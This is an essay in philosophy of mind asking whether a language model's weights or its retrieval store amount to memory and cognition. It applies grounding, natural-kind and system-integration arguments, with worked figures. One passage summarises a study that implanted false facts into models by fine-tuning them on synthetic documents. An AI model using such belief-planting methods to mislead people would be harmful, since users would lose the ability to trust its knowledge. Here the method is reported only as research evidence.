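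### Causal links and a history of selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a language model are about anything in the world or only seem so to the people who read its output. Researchers use "grounding" to mean connecting a representation to its referent, to sensory representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, or to entries in a knowledge base. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the connection to a referent, which they call referential grounding, links representations to the world.

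A retrieval database is one example of a knowledge base, and some have suggested that a model's weights may function like one too. In both cases, the entries would still need something to make them meaningful. Holding information therefore doesn't give the weights a better claim to underived content than the store has. Any better claim would have to come from how the model's internal states are connected with the world.

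The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The system's internal states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. A history of selection has given those states the function of carrying this information.

The edge-detecting neurons meet both conditions, because they fire when an edge is in view and evolution selected them for doing so. The second condition also explains how a representation can be wrong. When such a neuron fires without an edge in view, it fails to perform its function. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such function, so it can't misrepresent anything.

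For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people wrote the training text while living in the world, so the text carries much information about it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they know about only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière then imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings would have much richer information than a language model, but it would still be learning from other people's encounters with the world. They therefore regard the difference between the network and a language model as one of degree.

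Their main argument for the second condition is about fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, partly by whether they are true. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Internal states that carry information about the world persist because they help the model give true answers. In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that instructions and examples in a prompt can give a model temporary functions, such as matching colour names to numerical codes, without changing its weights. If so, some of a model's functions could depend on text that a search had just put into its context window.

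Intrinsic meaning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term, can include derived content. The second version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* counts the sentences people utter as intrinsically meaningful because they mean something whether or not anyone interprets them, but Adams and Aizawa treat the content of those sentences as derived. Only Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim about internal states, which no convention covers, could therefore show that the weights meet the underived-content requirement.

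Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that theories based on selection became credible through their application to animals. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, whereas a model that gives a false answer gets a low score from a person. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world is derived entirely from its human raters.

The model does borrow from its raters' knowledge of the world, but that needn't make its content derived. A pupil who learns the capitals of Europe from a teacher's corrections also relies on someone else's knowledge, and her memory of the capitals is as underived as Inga's memory of the museum. The dependence on raters does make it harder to say what the model's states represent. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, so a state's function may be to track the facts or to track the raters' opinions. Either would meet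 Adams and Aizawa's requirement, because a state that represents somebody's opinion without relying on a convention still has underived content.

### What gradient descent selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition is about selection, so it matters how training changes a network. The usual method is gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the software changes every weight θᵢ by

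Δθᵢ = −η × ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here L measures the error in the network's predictions, ∂L/∂θᵢ is how fast the error rises as the weight θᵢ increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Gradient descent isn't much like natural selection, because it usually changes one network gradually rather than acting on a population whose members reproduce or die out. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that on some leading theories of content, learning can provide the history that a function requires. Gradient descent has the feature that matters most for such theories. The network comes to compute certain activations because computing them reduced its errors, much as animals have edge detectors because detecting edges was useful.

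Some activations may have no function. Hearts make a noise as they pump, but evolution didn't select them for the noise. Similarly, an activation may carry information that the network never uses. If researchers can train a small program to read a fact off a network's activations, this shows only that the information is there. To show that an activation has the function of carrying that information, they also need evidence that the network uses it and that this use reduced the error during training.

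The best evidence of this kind comes from board games. In a Brains Blog post about their published paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research on networks trained to predict legal moves. These networks encode the position on the board, and the encoding causally affects their predictions. Which moves are legal depends on the position, so keeping track of it would have reduced errors in training. The paper still faces an objection from *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), which asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. In a board game, the list of past moves fixes the position. A sceptic can therefore say that the network's state represents a pattern in the list rather than the pieces on a board, and the experiments don't rule this out.

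Facts about the wider world are harder still. Training a network to predict text rewards it for matching what people write. If most authors credited Peano with Gödel's proof, training would strengthen whatever led the network to write "Peano". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting the next token is, in itself, a function within language, so their argument relies mainly on human feedback.

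Adams and Aizawa's requirement is easier to meet than Coelho Mollo and Millière's, because it asks only for some underived content, which need not be about anything outside language. If an activation has the function of indicating that the next word is likely to be "days", then on a selection-based theory it represents something about the coming text without depending on anyone's convention. The weights would then pass even if nothing in the model represented refunds. But this would do very little to show that the model remembers the refund policy, since a state about the word "days" is not a memory about returning headphones. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all.

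Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they behave successfully. If tuning is enough for underived content, the internal states of an oven's temperature controller have it too. Adams and Aizawa could accept this, because they regard underived content as necessary but not sufficient for cognition. However, a requirement that an oven controller can meet is unlikely to exclude everything in a retrieval system except the model.

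### Retrievers and indexes trained for the model

In the shop's system, the embedding model and the language model were trained separately. Developers can also train them together, so that the search learns which passages help the language model to answer. One way is to treat the search as assigning each chunk c a probability and to calculate

P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(c | question; φ) × P(answer | question, c; θ)

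where φ stands for the weights of the retriever, the network that scores the chunks, and θ for those of the language model. Training then adjusts both sets of weights to make the correct answer more probable. If the retriever converts its scores into probabilities in the usual way, the pressure on the score of a chunk is

P(c | question) × [P(answer | question, c) / P(answer | question) − 1]

Suppose the retriever gives the refund paragraph and a paragraph about delivery a probability of 0.5 each. The language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the refund paragraph in its prompt and 0.1 with the delivery paragraph. The overall probability of the correct answer is then 0.5, so the pressure is 0.5 × (0.9/0.5 − 1) = +0.4 on the refund paragraph's score and −0.4 on the delivery paragraph's. Training moves the refund paragraph up the results because it made the correct answer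 more likely.

This same process was supposed to give the language model's activations their functions. Anyone who accepts that argument for the weights should accept it for the retriever, whose vectors have their form because they carried information that led to correct answers. If developers recompute the stored vectors as the retriever improves, the vectors in the index share this history. Vectors therefore fall in the second row of the table, in which both sides pass.

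Some developers train only the part of the retriever that encodes questions and leave the stored vectors unchanged. The stored vectors then get any function they have from the embedding model's earlier training, as they do in the shop's index. Joint training adds the function of serving one particular language model, which could matter on Dretske's theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the base model or some larger arrangement bears the content in such systems, and suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

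None of this training changes the words of the refund paragraph, which still get their meaning from convention. But an agent can also select among the records in its store. Imagine one that counts how often each saved note leads to a correct answer, keeps the successful notes and deletes the rest. A surviving note carries information about the world and has survived because it does, so it seems to meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. A critic can answer that the note carries this information only through English words, so the selection acted on content the note already had by convention. That answer would not exclude the vectors in a jointly trained index, because they had no conventional meaning before training shaped them.

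## Whether recall from weights and recall from a store are the same kind of process

Adams and Aizawa's other condition is that a cognitive process must be the right kind of causal process. Once the developer has retrained the shop's model on the refund rule, the assistant can state the rule by recalling it from its weights or by searching the retrieval store, and the customer reads the same sentence either way. If the two routes work so differently that they would not count as the same kind of process in any science, a critic has a reason to count only one of them as memory, even if the question of underived content is unresolved.

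### A scientific kind and an assortment of tools

Psychologists have found regularities that hold across many people and tasks. One is Weber's law, that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size (ΔI = k × I). Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of about 4 grams when the weight is 200 grams. Other laws describe how people form and recall memories. Adams and Aizawa take such regularities as evidence that cognitive processes form a scientific kind, found in brains and not in tools.

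Tools share no such regularities. Adams and Aizawa ask what information-processing principles a piece of string, a rock and a DVD player have in common. A science of brains and tools together would have to cover an endless list of such objects.

Clark thinks it unwise to rule out such a science in advance. Power laws describe the sizes of cities and the frequencies of words and of avalanches in sandpiles, so one framework might also cover how Otto's brain and his notebook store information. Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark has shown only that this is possible. A shared description wouldn't be enough anyway, because physics already describes brains and notebooks in the same terms, and Clark needs one that describes both as cognitive.

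Clark also suggests that cognition inside the head may itself be a mix of different kinds of process. For instance, the processes that give us visual experience may be quite separate from those that guide our hands. Adams and Aizawa accept that the brain contains several kinds of process, but they argue that the number is limited because genes and development restrict what neurons can do.

The contrast is less sharp for retrieval stores than for tools in general, since nobody proposes to include tools such as string. Many retrieval stores work much like the shop's, and engineers already study regularities in them, such as how chunk size affects what a search finds. A critic therefore needs to show that retrieval in particular differs from recall from the weights. The best-known argument of this form is about notebooks.

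### Two effects that a notebook need not show

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert asks whether somebody who relied on a notebook would show the effects that psychologists have measured in human memory.

One is negative transfer, in which earlier learning makes new learning harder. Suppose a woman memorises a list of married couples that includes John and Sally. An experimenter then tells her that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks her to learn the new pairs, in which John is married to Mary. She learns this list more slowly than she learned the first or would learn a list of new names, because "John" still brings Sally to mind. If she uses a notebook instead, she can write "John, Mary" as she hears it, put the old list aside and give the right answer at her first attempt. She could lose the new list, but Rupert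 sees no reason to expect people to lose written lists at about the same rate as they forget memorised ones.

The other is the generation effect, in which people remember items better when they make their own connections between them. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked people to learn pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". One group read sentences that linked the words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and another group made up its own. When shown "cow" later, the people who had made up sentences were significantly better at recalling "ball".

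Rupert imagines repeating this experiment with notebooks. The experimenter writes each pair in a person's notebook, along with either a ready-made sentence or one that the person invented, and the person may look at the notebook during the test. Both groups should do equally well, since they only have to read out the answer. If people wrote the entries themselves, they might find the right page more easily in an untidy notebook, but this would help with both kinds of sentence. Putting all the pairs on one page would remove this advantage.

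Rupert argues that these effects are unavoidable when people rely on their own memories, whereas external storage could show them but need not, so psychologists need two categories. A defender of the extended view can't dismiss the effects as breakdowns, because one of them, the generation effect, helps people remember. Rupert also argues from conservatism that we needn't revise our idea of where a person's mind ends, because the embedded view explains the same behaviour by describing how she uses her notebook.

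He also argues from conversation. People follow a long discussion by keeping a running model of what has been said, and a person who tried to do this on paper would constantly be writing and turning pages. Language models show that this difficulty comes partly from how slowly humans read and write. A chat system normally sends the model the written record of the conversation at every turn, and the conversation still flows. However, that record is already in the model's context window, while a paragraph in the shop's store enters the window only if the search selects it.

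### From Otto's notebook to a whole library

One reply to Rupert is that the effects he lists are details. In a coarse-grained description, memory is whatever stores information and makes it available when needed, so Inga's brain and Otto's notebook both contain memories, although only Inga's brain shows negative transfer. Rupert's effects belong to a fine-grained description, which includes how quickly a system learns, what it confuses and how it forgets.

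A coarse-grained account of remembering counts too much as memory. Rupert describes a man who lives in a library. If having some sort of access to information is enough for remembering it, the man remembers everything in every book there, and anyone with a phone remembers much of the web. This is cognitive bloat again, which Clark's conditions about trust and easy access are partly meant to prevent.

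Rupert objects that such a broad notion of memory explains nothing. The man in the library may answer questions that other people can't, but most people could find the answers with enough time and motivation. Explaining who succeeds requires knowing what kind of access each person has and how they search. Similarly, to explain why an assistant misses a refund rule when the paragraph is in an oversized chunk, an engineer has to know about vectors, not just that the assistant has access to the policy.

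Fine grain has the opposite problem. Mark Sprevak, another philosopher, asks us to imagine intelligent Martians with green slime instead of neurons, whose learning and reaction times differ from ours. It seems wrong to say that they have no mental states because they lack some quirk of human psychology. Sprevak concludes that any account of mental states by their roles has to be coarse enough to include Martians, but he thinks that it will then include far too much. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, sets out Sprevak's argument in roughly these steps:

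1. A desktop computer contains a program that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead. Its owner has never run it.
2. A Martian could have a process in its head that used the same method. We would count this as part of the Martian's mind, even if the Martian never used it.
3. By the parity principle, whatever counts as cognitive in the head also counts outside it if it plays the same role.
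4. Therefore the program on the desktop is part of its owner's mind.

Sprevak finds the conclusion absurd and blames functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role rather than by what it is made of. Clark and Chalmers rely on some version of this theory in their argument about Otto.

Wheeler rejects step 2. Martians could have minds without everything in their heads being part of those minds. Human heads contain glial cells, which hold neurons in place and supply them with nutrients, and nobody thinks this work is cognitive. Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, adds that the program doesn't qualify because it isn't integrated with its owner's other mental states, and that moving it into a head wouldn't integrate it.

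This is a good answer to the example, although Wheeler admits in his earlier paper that our judgements depend on which case we consider first, so someone who begins with the Martian may call the unused process part of its mind. The answer also supports the case for the shop's store more than the case for the library. The harness searches the store for every customer's question, whereas the calendar program does nothing.

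*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* gives a different answer to Sprevak's *Extended Cognition and Functionalism*. It separates what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a belief. The standard for psychological states in general can be loose enough to include Martians, while the standard for human belief stays strict and requires, for example, certain relations to consciousness or deliberate judgement. Entries in a human notebook might fail the standard for human belief, and they have no relations to Martian states either. For a language model, the question then becomes which relations matter. A record in the store affects the model's other states only after it enters the context window, but no one has worked out which relations a model's beliefs would need.

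### A person without the generation effect

Against Rupert, Wheeler imagines someone whose brain stores and retrieves information well but shows no generation effect. No psychologist would say that she had no memory, so the generation effect can't be essential to memory. A notebook therefore shouldn't be disqualified for lacking it.

Wheeler takes seriously Mark Rowlands's objection that the two sides are at a stalemate. Rupert seems to assume that human details set the standard, and Wheeler seems to assume that they don't. Wheeler's example is meant to break the stalemate by giving a reason to prefer coarse grain that doesn't depend on notebooks.

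Wheeler doesn't think coarse grain is always right. He suggests that anything that deserves to be called cognitive should generalise flexibly and degrade gracefully, which means getting a little worse when slightly damaged instead of failing outright. Neural networks have these properties because of how their many small units interact, which is a fine-grained fact about them. Slight random damage to a large network's weights will usually make it a little worse at many things, whereas deleting the refund paragraph from the store removes one rule completely and leaves every other record as it was. By this standard, the text in a store looks less cognitive than the weights do. But Wheeler applies the requirement to a whole cognitive architecture, so the store needn't meet it alone, and an assistant that loses one paragraph still answers every other question.

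### Whether "memory" names a natural kind

In *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, Rupert (2013) says that many critics misread his earlier argument as claiming that something must resemble human memory in detail to count as memory. He says he was arguing against Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that a wider notion of belief, one that includes Otto's, would pick out something more like a natural kind. Rupert uses "natural kind" to mean only a category that successful science needs for its explanations.

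Rupert argues that this suggestion faces a dilemma. Psychologists use fine-grained categories, such as memory that shows the generation effect, to explain things, but notebooks don't belong to those categories. Notebooks do belong to the coarse-grained category of anything that stores and retrieves information, but psychologists don't use that category to explain anything.

Rupert supports the second half of the dilemma with a test. Scientists often model one phenomenon and then extend the model to others by adding a term or adjusting a value. The phenomena belong to one broad kind if small changes of this sort are enough, but not if scientists have to start again with a new model. Rupert doubts that even the various human memory systems pass this test. He reports that, as far as he could tell, none of the hundreds of cognitive scientists at a large memory conference he attended in York in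 2011 presented research on memory in general.

The word "memory" can still be useful without naming a kind. Rupert compares it to "Bell Labs research", which groups many inventions by where people made them. He thinks psychologists might use "memory" in this way for the person in Wheeler's example. Likewise, he thinks Martians who behave as we do don't have memories in the scientific sense if no adjustment of our models would describe how they do it. Most people will find this hard to accept, but Rupert thinks intuitions about imaginary creatures shouldn't decide which categories science needs.

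In his 2015 paper, Wheeler tries to meet Rupert's standard with a real category, the physical symbol system, which combines symbols automatically according to their structure. He draws on the philosopher William Bechtel, who held that people do logic and mathematics through interactions between brain-like networks and written symbols outside them. Wheeler regards the network and the symbols together as an extended physical symbol system. He argues that classical psychologists already use the category of physical symbol systems and that its instances have enough in common to pass Rupert's test.

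A language model that works on retrieved text looks a lot like Bechtel's arrangement, which pairs a neural network with grammatical sentences. But a physical symbol system has to manipulate its symbols according to their structure, and the shop's search doesn't. It ranks whole chunks by their vectors, and the network processes their grammar. An agent that writes out equations and rearranges them line by line would be a much better example.

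### Would the weights pass a test of human likeness?

Rupert could use human memory as his standard because his question was about people. If we apply the same standard to a language model, its weights may not count as memory either.

Psychologists had long used pairs of lists like Rupert's to study forgetting as well as learning. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, gave a small neural network a task of this kind. People who had learned the second list could still recall about half of the first, but the network lost almost all of it. Developers can reduce such losses by mixing old material into later training, so we can't infer from this result how much today's models forget. But it shows that a network can store associations in its weights and forget them very differently from people. If memory required human forgetting curves, the network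 would have had no memory at all, even just after it had learned the first list.

The retrieval route, however, can show something close to negative transfer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models a stream of updates to the same items and asked only for the latest values. Although these came just before the question, accuracy fell steadily as the number of earlier updates grew, and the models often gave outdated values. Something similar could happen at the shop if the staff kept every old version of the refund policy in the retrieval store. Like the lists in Rupert's notebook, the records wouldn't alter one another, but the search might return several versions and the model might confuse them.

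Elaboration can help a store too. Anthropic's *Contextual Retrieval* (2024) describes having a language model write a short explanation of each chunk's place in its document, then adding it to the chunk before computing the vector. This reduced the rate at which searches missed relevant chunks from 5.7% to 3.7%. The result resembles the wider tendency for meaningful elaboration to improve recall, which Rupert says the generation effect illustrates. It isn't an example of the generation effect itself, because that effect depends on who makes the connection.

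Likeness to human recall therefore doesn't distinguish recall from the weights from recall from the store. It is fairer to compare the two ways the same model can come to state the same fact.

### The reversal curse

A well-known difference between the two routes concerns the order in which a sentence gives its information. Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with many rewordings of each. They then asked for the information in the same order and in the opposite order. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave these results:

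| Order in the training sentences | Correct in the same order | Correct in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

"The Reversal Curse" also reports a milder version of the pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The models could work out that B is A when "A is B" was in the context window, so these failures weren't caused by an inability to reason backwards.

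This looks like evidence for two kinds of memory. A person who reads the sentence about Hawthorne in the shop's store, or a model that has it in its prompt, can answer a question that gives either half of the sentence and asks for the other. The fine-tuned GPT-3 instead had something more like a habit of continuing one phrase with another.

Later work makes the difference look less basic. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same set of facts either by fine-tuning or by putting the whole set in its context window. Some sets used made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then tested the model on reversals and on conclusions that required combining several facts.

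The model scored near the maximum on the reversal curse facts when they were in its context window, and near zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Context usually also did better on the other tests, though the gap varied. Fine-tuning worked better on reversals when the facts were part of a larger, connected body of knowledge. The researchers then had a model draw inferences from the facts in context and added these to the training material. After fine-tuning on the expanded material, the model did about as well on the reversals as it had with the facts in context.

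The reversal curse also depends on how the network learns to predict text. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu, You and colleagues trained a model to fill in words missing from anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Their model did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem. Recall from weights therefore doesn't have to fail at reversal.

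These experiments test only part of the retrieval route, because Lampinen and colleagues put every relevant fact in the context window and nothing had to be found. A real store would first have to return the sentence about Hawthorne in answer to a question about *Abyssal Melodies*. A vector search should do this easily, because a chunk's vector is the same whether the question names Hawthorne or *Abyssal Melodies*. It may have more trouble with a question that needs facts from six separate chunks, since it has to select a few passages in advance and recall from weights does not.

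### How deeply a model holds a fact

By another measure, training has the advantage. Slocum, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried several ways of giving a model a false fact and tested how far the model then treated it as true. They looked at three things:

- whether the fact influenced answers to questions several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates
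- whether the model kept to the fact when someone challenged it or told it to examine its own beliefs
- whether the model's activations represented the fact in the way they represented things it had learned normally

Stating the fact in a prompt and directly editing a small number of weights both did poorly on these tests. Fine-tuning on many documents written by another model, all of which took the fact for granted, often produced something that behaved like ordinary knowledge. But when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world, it remained fragile and looked different from ordinary knowledge in the model's activations.

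The edited fact was in the weights too, yet it was about as shallow as the prompted one, so the results don't establish that weights hold beliefs and prompts don't. The successful method differed by presenting the fact in many settings, which gave training the chance to connect it with other things. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the prompt contained one statement while the successful method used many documents. A fairer test would put a large selection of those documents in the context window. The facts were also false, so the model's earlier training worked against them, whereas the shop's new refund rule contradicts very little that a model would have learned elsewhere.

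Even so, the result bears on Clark and Chalmers's claim that Otto's notebook entry about the museum guides his actions as Inga's belief guides hers. Inga's belief also affects many judgments for which she doesn't deliberately consult it, such as how long a taxi ride would take. A fact in a store can have such effects only when a search retrieves it, and a search prompted by a question about taxis might not retrieve it.

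### One record or thousands of repetitions

Recall from weights and recall from a store differ most in how a fact enters the system. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng, Roberts and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents were responsible, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without some of them, and accuracy fell on the questions whose documents they had removed.

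The refund paragraph has to appear in a store only once. Adding 9,999 copies would not make the assistant more confident of the rule, and might fill the search results with duplicates. A rare fact can still be hard to retrieve, as when the search for Clark's cat failed with long sections, but this is because of the wording and length of the chunk, not how often the fact occurs.

Recall from weights also fades much as human memory does. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park, Ye and colleagues, 2024) inserted new facts into a model's training and measured how well the model retained them as training continued on other text. The loss followed a power law, fast at first and then slower and slower. Rupert's 2004 paper cites power laws of forgetting as something that many human memory systems share and external stores probably lack, so in this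 respect the weights resemble human memory more than the store does. However, the forgetting stops when training does, and a finished model's weights are as stable as the shop's files.

### Two kinds of memory, two forms of one, or an effect of training?

Which answer fits depends on the stage of the process.

| Stage | Recall from weights | Recall from a store |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the fact in | Training changes many weights slightly, and the same weights also serve other facts | Software writes one record and leaves the others alone |
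| Finding it | The network's activations bring it out as the network processes the question | A search compares vectors and returns whole passages |
| Using it | The network generates an answer | The same network generates an answer, with the passage in its context window |

In the last row, the two routes share a mechanism, and the differences that Lampinen and colleagues found between them seem to result largely from current training methods. Richer training material removed much of the gap, and a different training task reduced errors on reversals. A critic who based the distinction on the reversal curse would have to revise it whenever training methods improved.

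In the first row, by contrast, no small adjustment turns a model of gradual change in shared weights into a model of writing a file. By Rupert's test, these are two kinds of process, and better training material wouldn't change that. The middle row is less clear, because both routes match a question against something learned or saved earlier. Both could be described as retrieval by similarity, though that description would omit most of what engineers need to predict when each will fail.

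Someone who defines memory by its role can call recall from weights and recall from a store two forms of one kind. That is true at a coarse grain, but it doesn't predict which facts the assistant will miss. At the finer grain Rupert prefers, the weights and the store are different kinds of storage, though one network uses both in much the same way.

A difference between the two kinds of recall doesn't show that only one of them is cognitive. Rupert thinks that human memory consists of several kinds, and nobody concludes that all but one lie outside the mind. Adams and Aizawa could answer that brain processes need only differ from processes in tools. But that answer works for people because everyone already agrees that people remember with their brains. There is no such agreement about language models, so a critic who excludes the store because it works differently from the weights still has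 to explain why the weights should set the standard. In Clark and Chalmers's story, Inga's memory matters because she can use what she knows for whatever she is doing. In experiments, GPT-3 could do this better with a sentence about Hawthorne in its prompt than with the same sentence in its weights, which makes the weights harder to defend as the standard.

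## Cognition as a persisting, integrated system

Rupert's argument about memory effects compares one process with another, but on his more general theory, a process is cognitive because of the system it belongs to. *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind* (Rupert, 2009) holds that cognitive states are states of an integrated set of mechanisms that produce language use, memory, decision-making and other intelligent behaviour. On this theory, the shop's store could be part of a cognitive system if it belonged to such a set, even if it held only conventional English and worked nothing like a brain.

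The set also has to last. A person keeps roughly the same eyes, motor control and memory from one day to the next, but uses a particular shopping list or map only temporarily. According to Rupert, nearly all successful models of individual behaviour separate a lasting architecture from the temporary causes that work with it. A critic can therefore say that a language model's weights belong to its architecture and that retrieved text is only a temporary cause.

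### At least one system, and at most one

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, gives a two-step argument that human cognition normally stays inside the body:

1. There is at least one cognitive system inside the skin. Psychologists follow the same people while varying the materials they work with, and find consistent patterns. For example, people tend to believe a statement more readily if they have met it before. A stable, integrated system inside each person best explains why this research succeeds.
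2. There is no reason to add a larger one. Clark and Chalmers describe a Scrabble player who rearranges her tiles to help her think of words. The embedded view explains this with the player's internal system, the tiles and the interaction between them. The extended view needs all three as well, and adds only that together they form another cognitive system, which explains nothing more.

Rupert does not claim that the first step excludes larger systems, because that would assume what he is trying to prove.

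The first step carries over quite well to language models. Researchers give one trained model thousands of different prompts and find patterns that belong to that model, such as GPT-3's failures with reversed facts. The second step carries over too, since a description of the network, the store and the software between them seems to explain everything the shop's assistant does. A defender of the extended view could reply that companies also test whole assistants and find consistent patterns, so perhaps the whole assistant is the system we are already committed to, and the network is the unnecessary addition. But the network is the better candidate for the starting point, because its patterns reappear when someone connects it to a different store, and the store answers no questions without a network.

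Rupert concedes that if we believe in the internal system because its parts are integrated in a certain way, we must also accept any other system whose parts are integrated in that way, wherever they are. He allows that an iPhone could be part of its owner's cognitive system if it consistently contributed to many kinds of intelligent behaviour in many settings. His argument from simplicity therefore counts only against adding a different kind of system. Whether a particular store belongs to the cognitive system depends on how integrated it is with the rest, so Rupert needs a way to measure integration.

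### The measure, step by step

Rupert regards flexibility as the heart of intelligence. He thinks that people achieve it because they have many mechanisms that can work together in different combinations, so that they can switch from one task to another. His measure, the conditional probability of co-contribution, is meant to pick out those mechanisms. It has seven steps:

1. Take one subject at one time, and list the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any form of intelligent behaviour. Form every possible group of two or more of them.
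2. Divide each group into two parts in every possible way. For each form of behaviour, find the probability that all the mechanisms in one part contribute, given that all those in the other part do.
3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the natural gap between the higher and the lower ones, and keep the entries above it.
5. Count how many times each mechanism appears in the entries kept, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
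6. Find a statistically significant gap in the second ranking.
7. The cognitive system consists of the mechanisms above that gap and nothing else.

Rupert illustrates this with a person avoiding obstacles. Three visual mechanisms detect edges, judge distance and work out shapes from shading, and a fourth mechanism controls movement. The visual mechanisms nearly always contribute together, so the probability that one contributes, given that another does, is high. The probability that shape-from-shading contributes, given only that the movement mechanism does, is lower, because people can cross a familiar room in the dark.

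These four mechanisms give 50 probabilities for a single form of behaviour. In general, n mechanisms give 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, because each mechanism can be in the part whose contribution we are predicting, in the part we take as given, or in neither, and both parts must contain at least one mechanism. Ten mechanisms would give 57,002. Nobody could carry out the whole procedure for a brain, but Rupert offers the steps to explain what integration is, not as practical instructions.

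The steps don't refer to the boundary of the body, and Rupert (2011), in *Cognitive systems and the supersized mind*, describes the measure as covering both internal and external mechanisms. He expects, though, that even better measures would probably keep human cognition inside the body. His main reason is that most external aids are special-purpose tools. Such a tool may appear in many high-probability entries for one form of behaviour but in none for the others, so its count at step 5 is low.

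### A policy store in four kinds of task

The measure applies only to subjects with a reasonably wide range of behaviour, so the shop's customer assistant is a poor test. A better one would be an assistant for the shop's staff that chats, writes code, does arithmetic and answers questions about company policy. Three of its mechanisms are the network's attention layers, which move information between tokens, its feed-forward layers, which then process each token separately, and a store of company policies together with its search.

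The invented figures below show the share of answers to which each mechanism contributes. The store contributes only when the text it returns affects the answer. In the narrow version, the assistant uses the store only for policy questions. In the wide version, the store also occasionally helps with other tasks, such as when a programmer needs to follow the company's rules on customer data.

| Form of behaviour | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Store, narrow version | Store, wide version |
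|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Coding | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Policy questions | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

Three mechanisms give 12 probabilities for each form of behaviour. They take only a few different values, as policy questions and coding show:

| Type of probability | How many | Policy questions | Coding, wide version | Coding, narrow version |
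|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of layer contributes, given that the other does | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layers contribute, given that the store does (with or without other layers) | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| The store contributes (with or without other layers), given that layers do | 5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 |

The undefined entries would require dividing by zero, because in the narrow version the store has never contributed to any coding. For step 4, the obvious gap lies between 0.95 and 0.05. Counting how often each mechanism appears above it, over all four forms of behaviour, gives these totals:

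| Mechanism | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 16 | 28 |
| Feed-forward layers | 16 | 28 |
| Store | 10 | 25 |

Three mechanisms are too few for a statistical test at step 6, but the direction is clear. The store's total is well below the others' in the narrow version, as Rupert expects of a special-purpose tool, but nearly matches them in the wide version. Dividing the network into more mechanisms, such as its individual layers, doesn't change this much. The store's total is always more than half of a layer's total in the narrow version and more than five-sixths in the wide one.

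### When dependence runs one way

In the wide version, the store catches up in number of appearances because of a few occasional uses. It contributes to only 1% of arithmetic answers, but the network always contributes to those answers too. The probability of the attention layers given the store is therefore 1, while the probability of the store given the attention layers is 0.01. An entry above the gap counts as an appearance for every mechanism in it, including those we took as given, so the store gains appearances simply because the network is always running.

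Rupert could have counted differently, but his example of a disused brain mechanism requires this method. The mechanism keeps half its appearances after it falls out of use, because the other mechanisms were always in use when it was. The same reasoning would support counting a pencil as part of a cognitive system, since someone who uses a pencil to write, calculate or plan a journey nearly always concentrates on what she is doing, even though she usually concentrates without a pencil.

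One of Rupert's refinements discounts probabilities that rest on very few events. This would deal with a store that had only ever helped with two coding questions. But if the assistant has answered 10,000 coding questions, 2% of them is 200, which is not a small sample.

Another possible repair is to count a mechanism only when it is in the part whose contribution we are predicting. In the wide version, the totals would then be 17 for each kind of layer and 5 for the store, so the store would gain nothing from being used occasionally. But this would also exclude specialised parts of a network. In some models, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, known as experts. An expert that contributed to 2% of coding answers would be in the same position as the store, even though it consists of weights.

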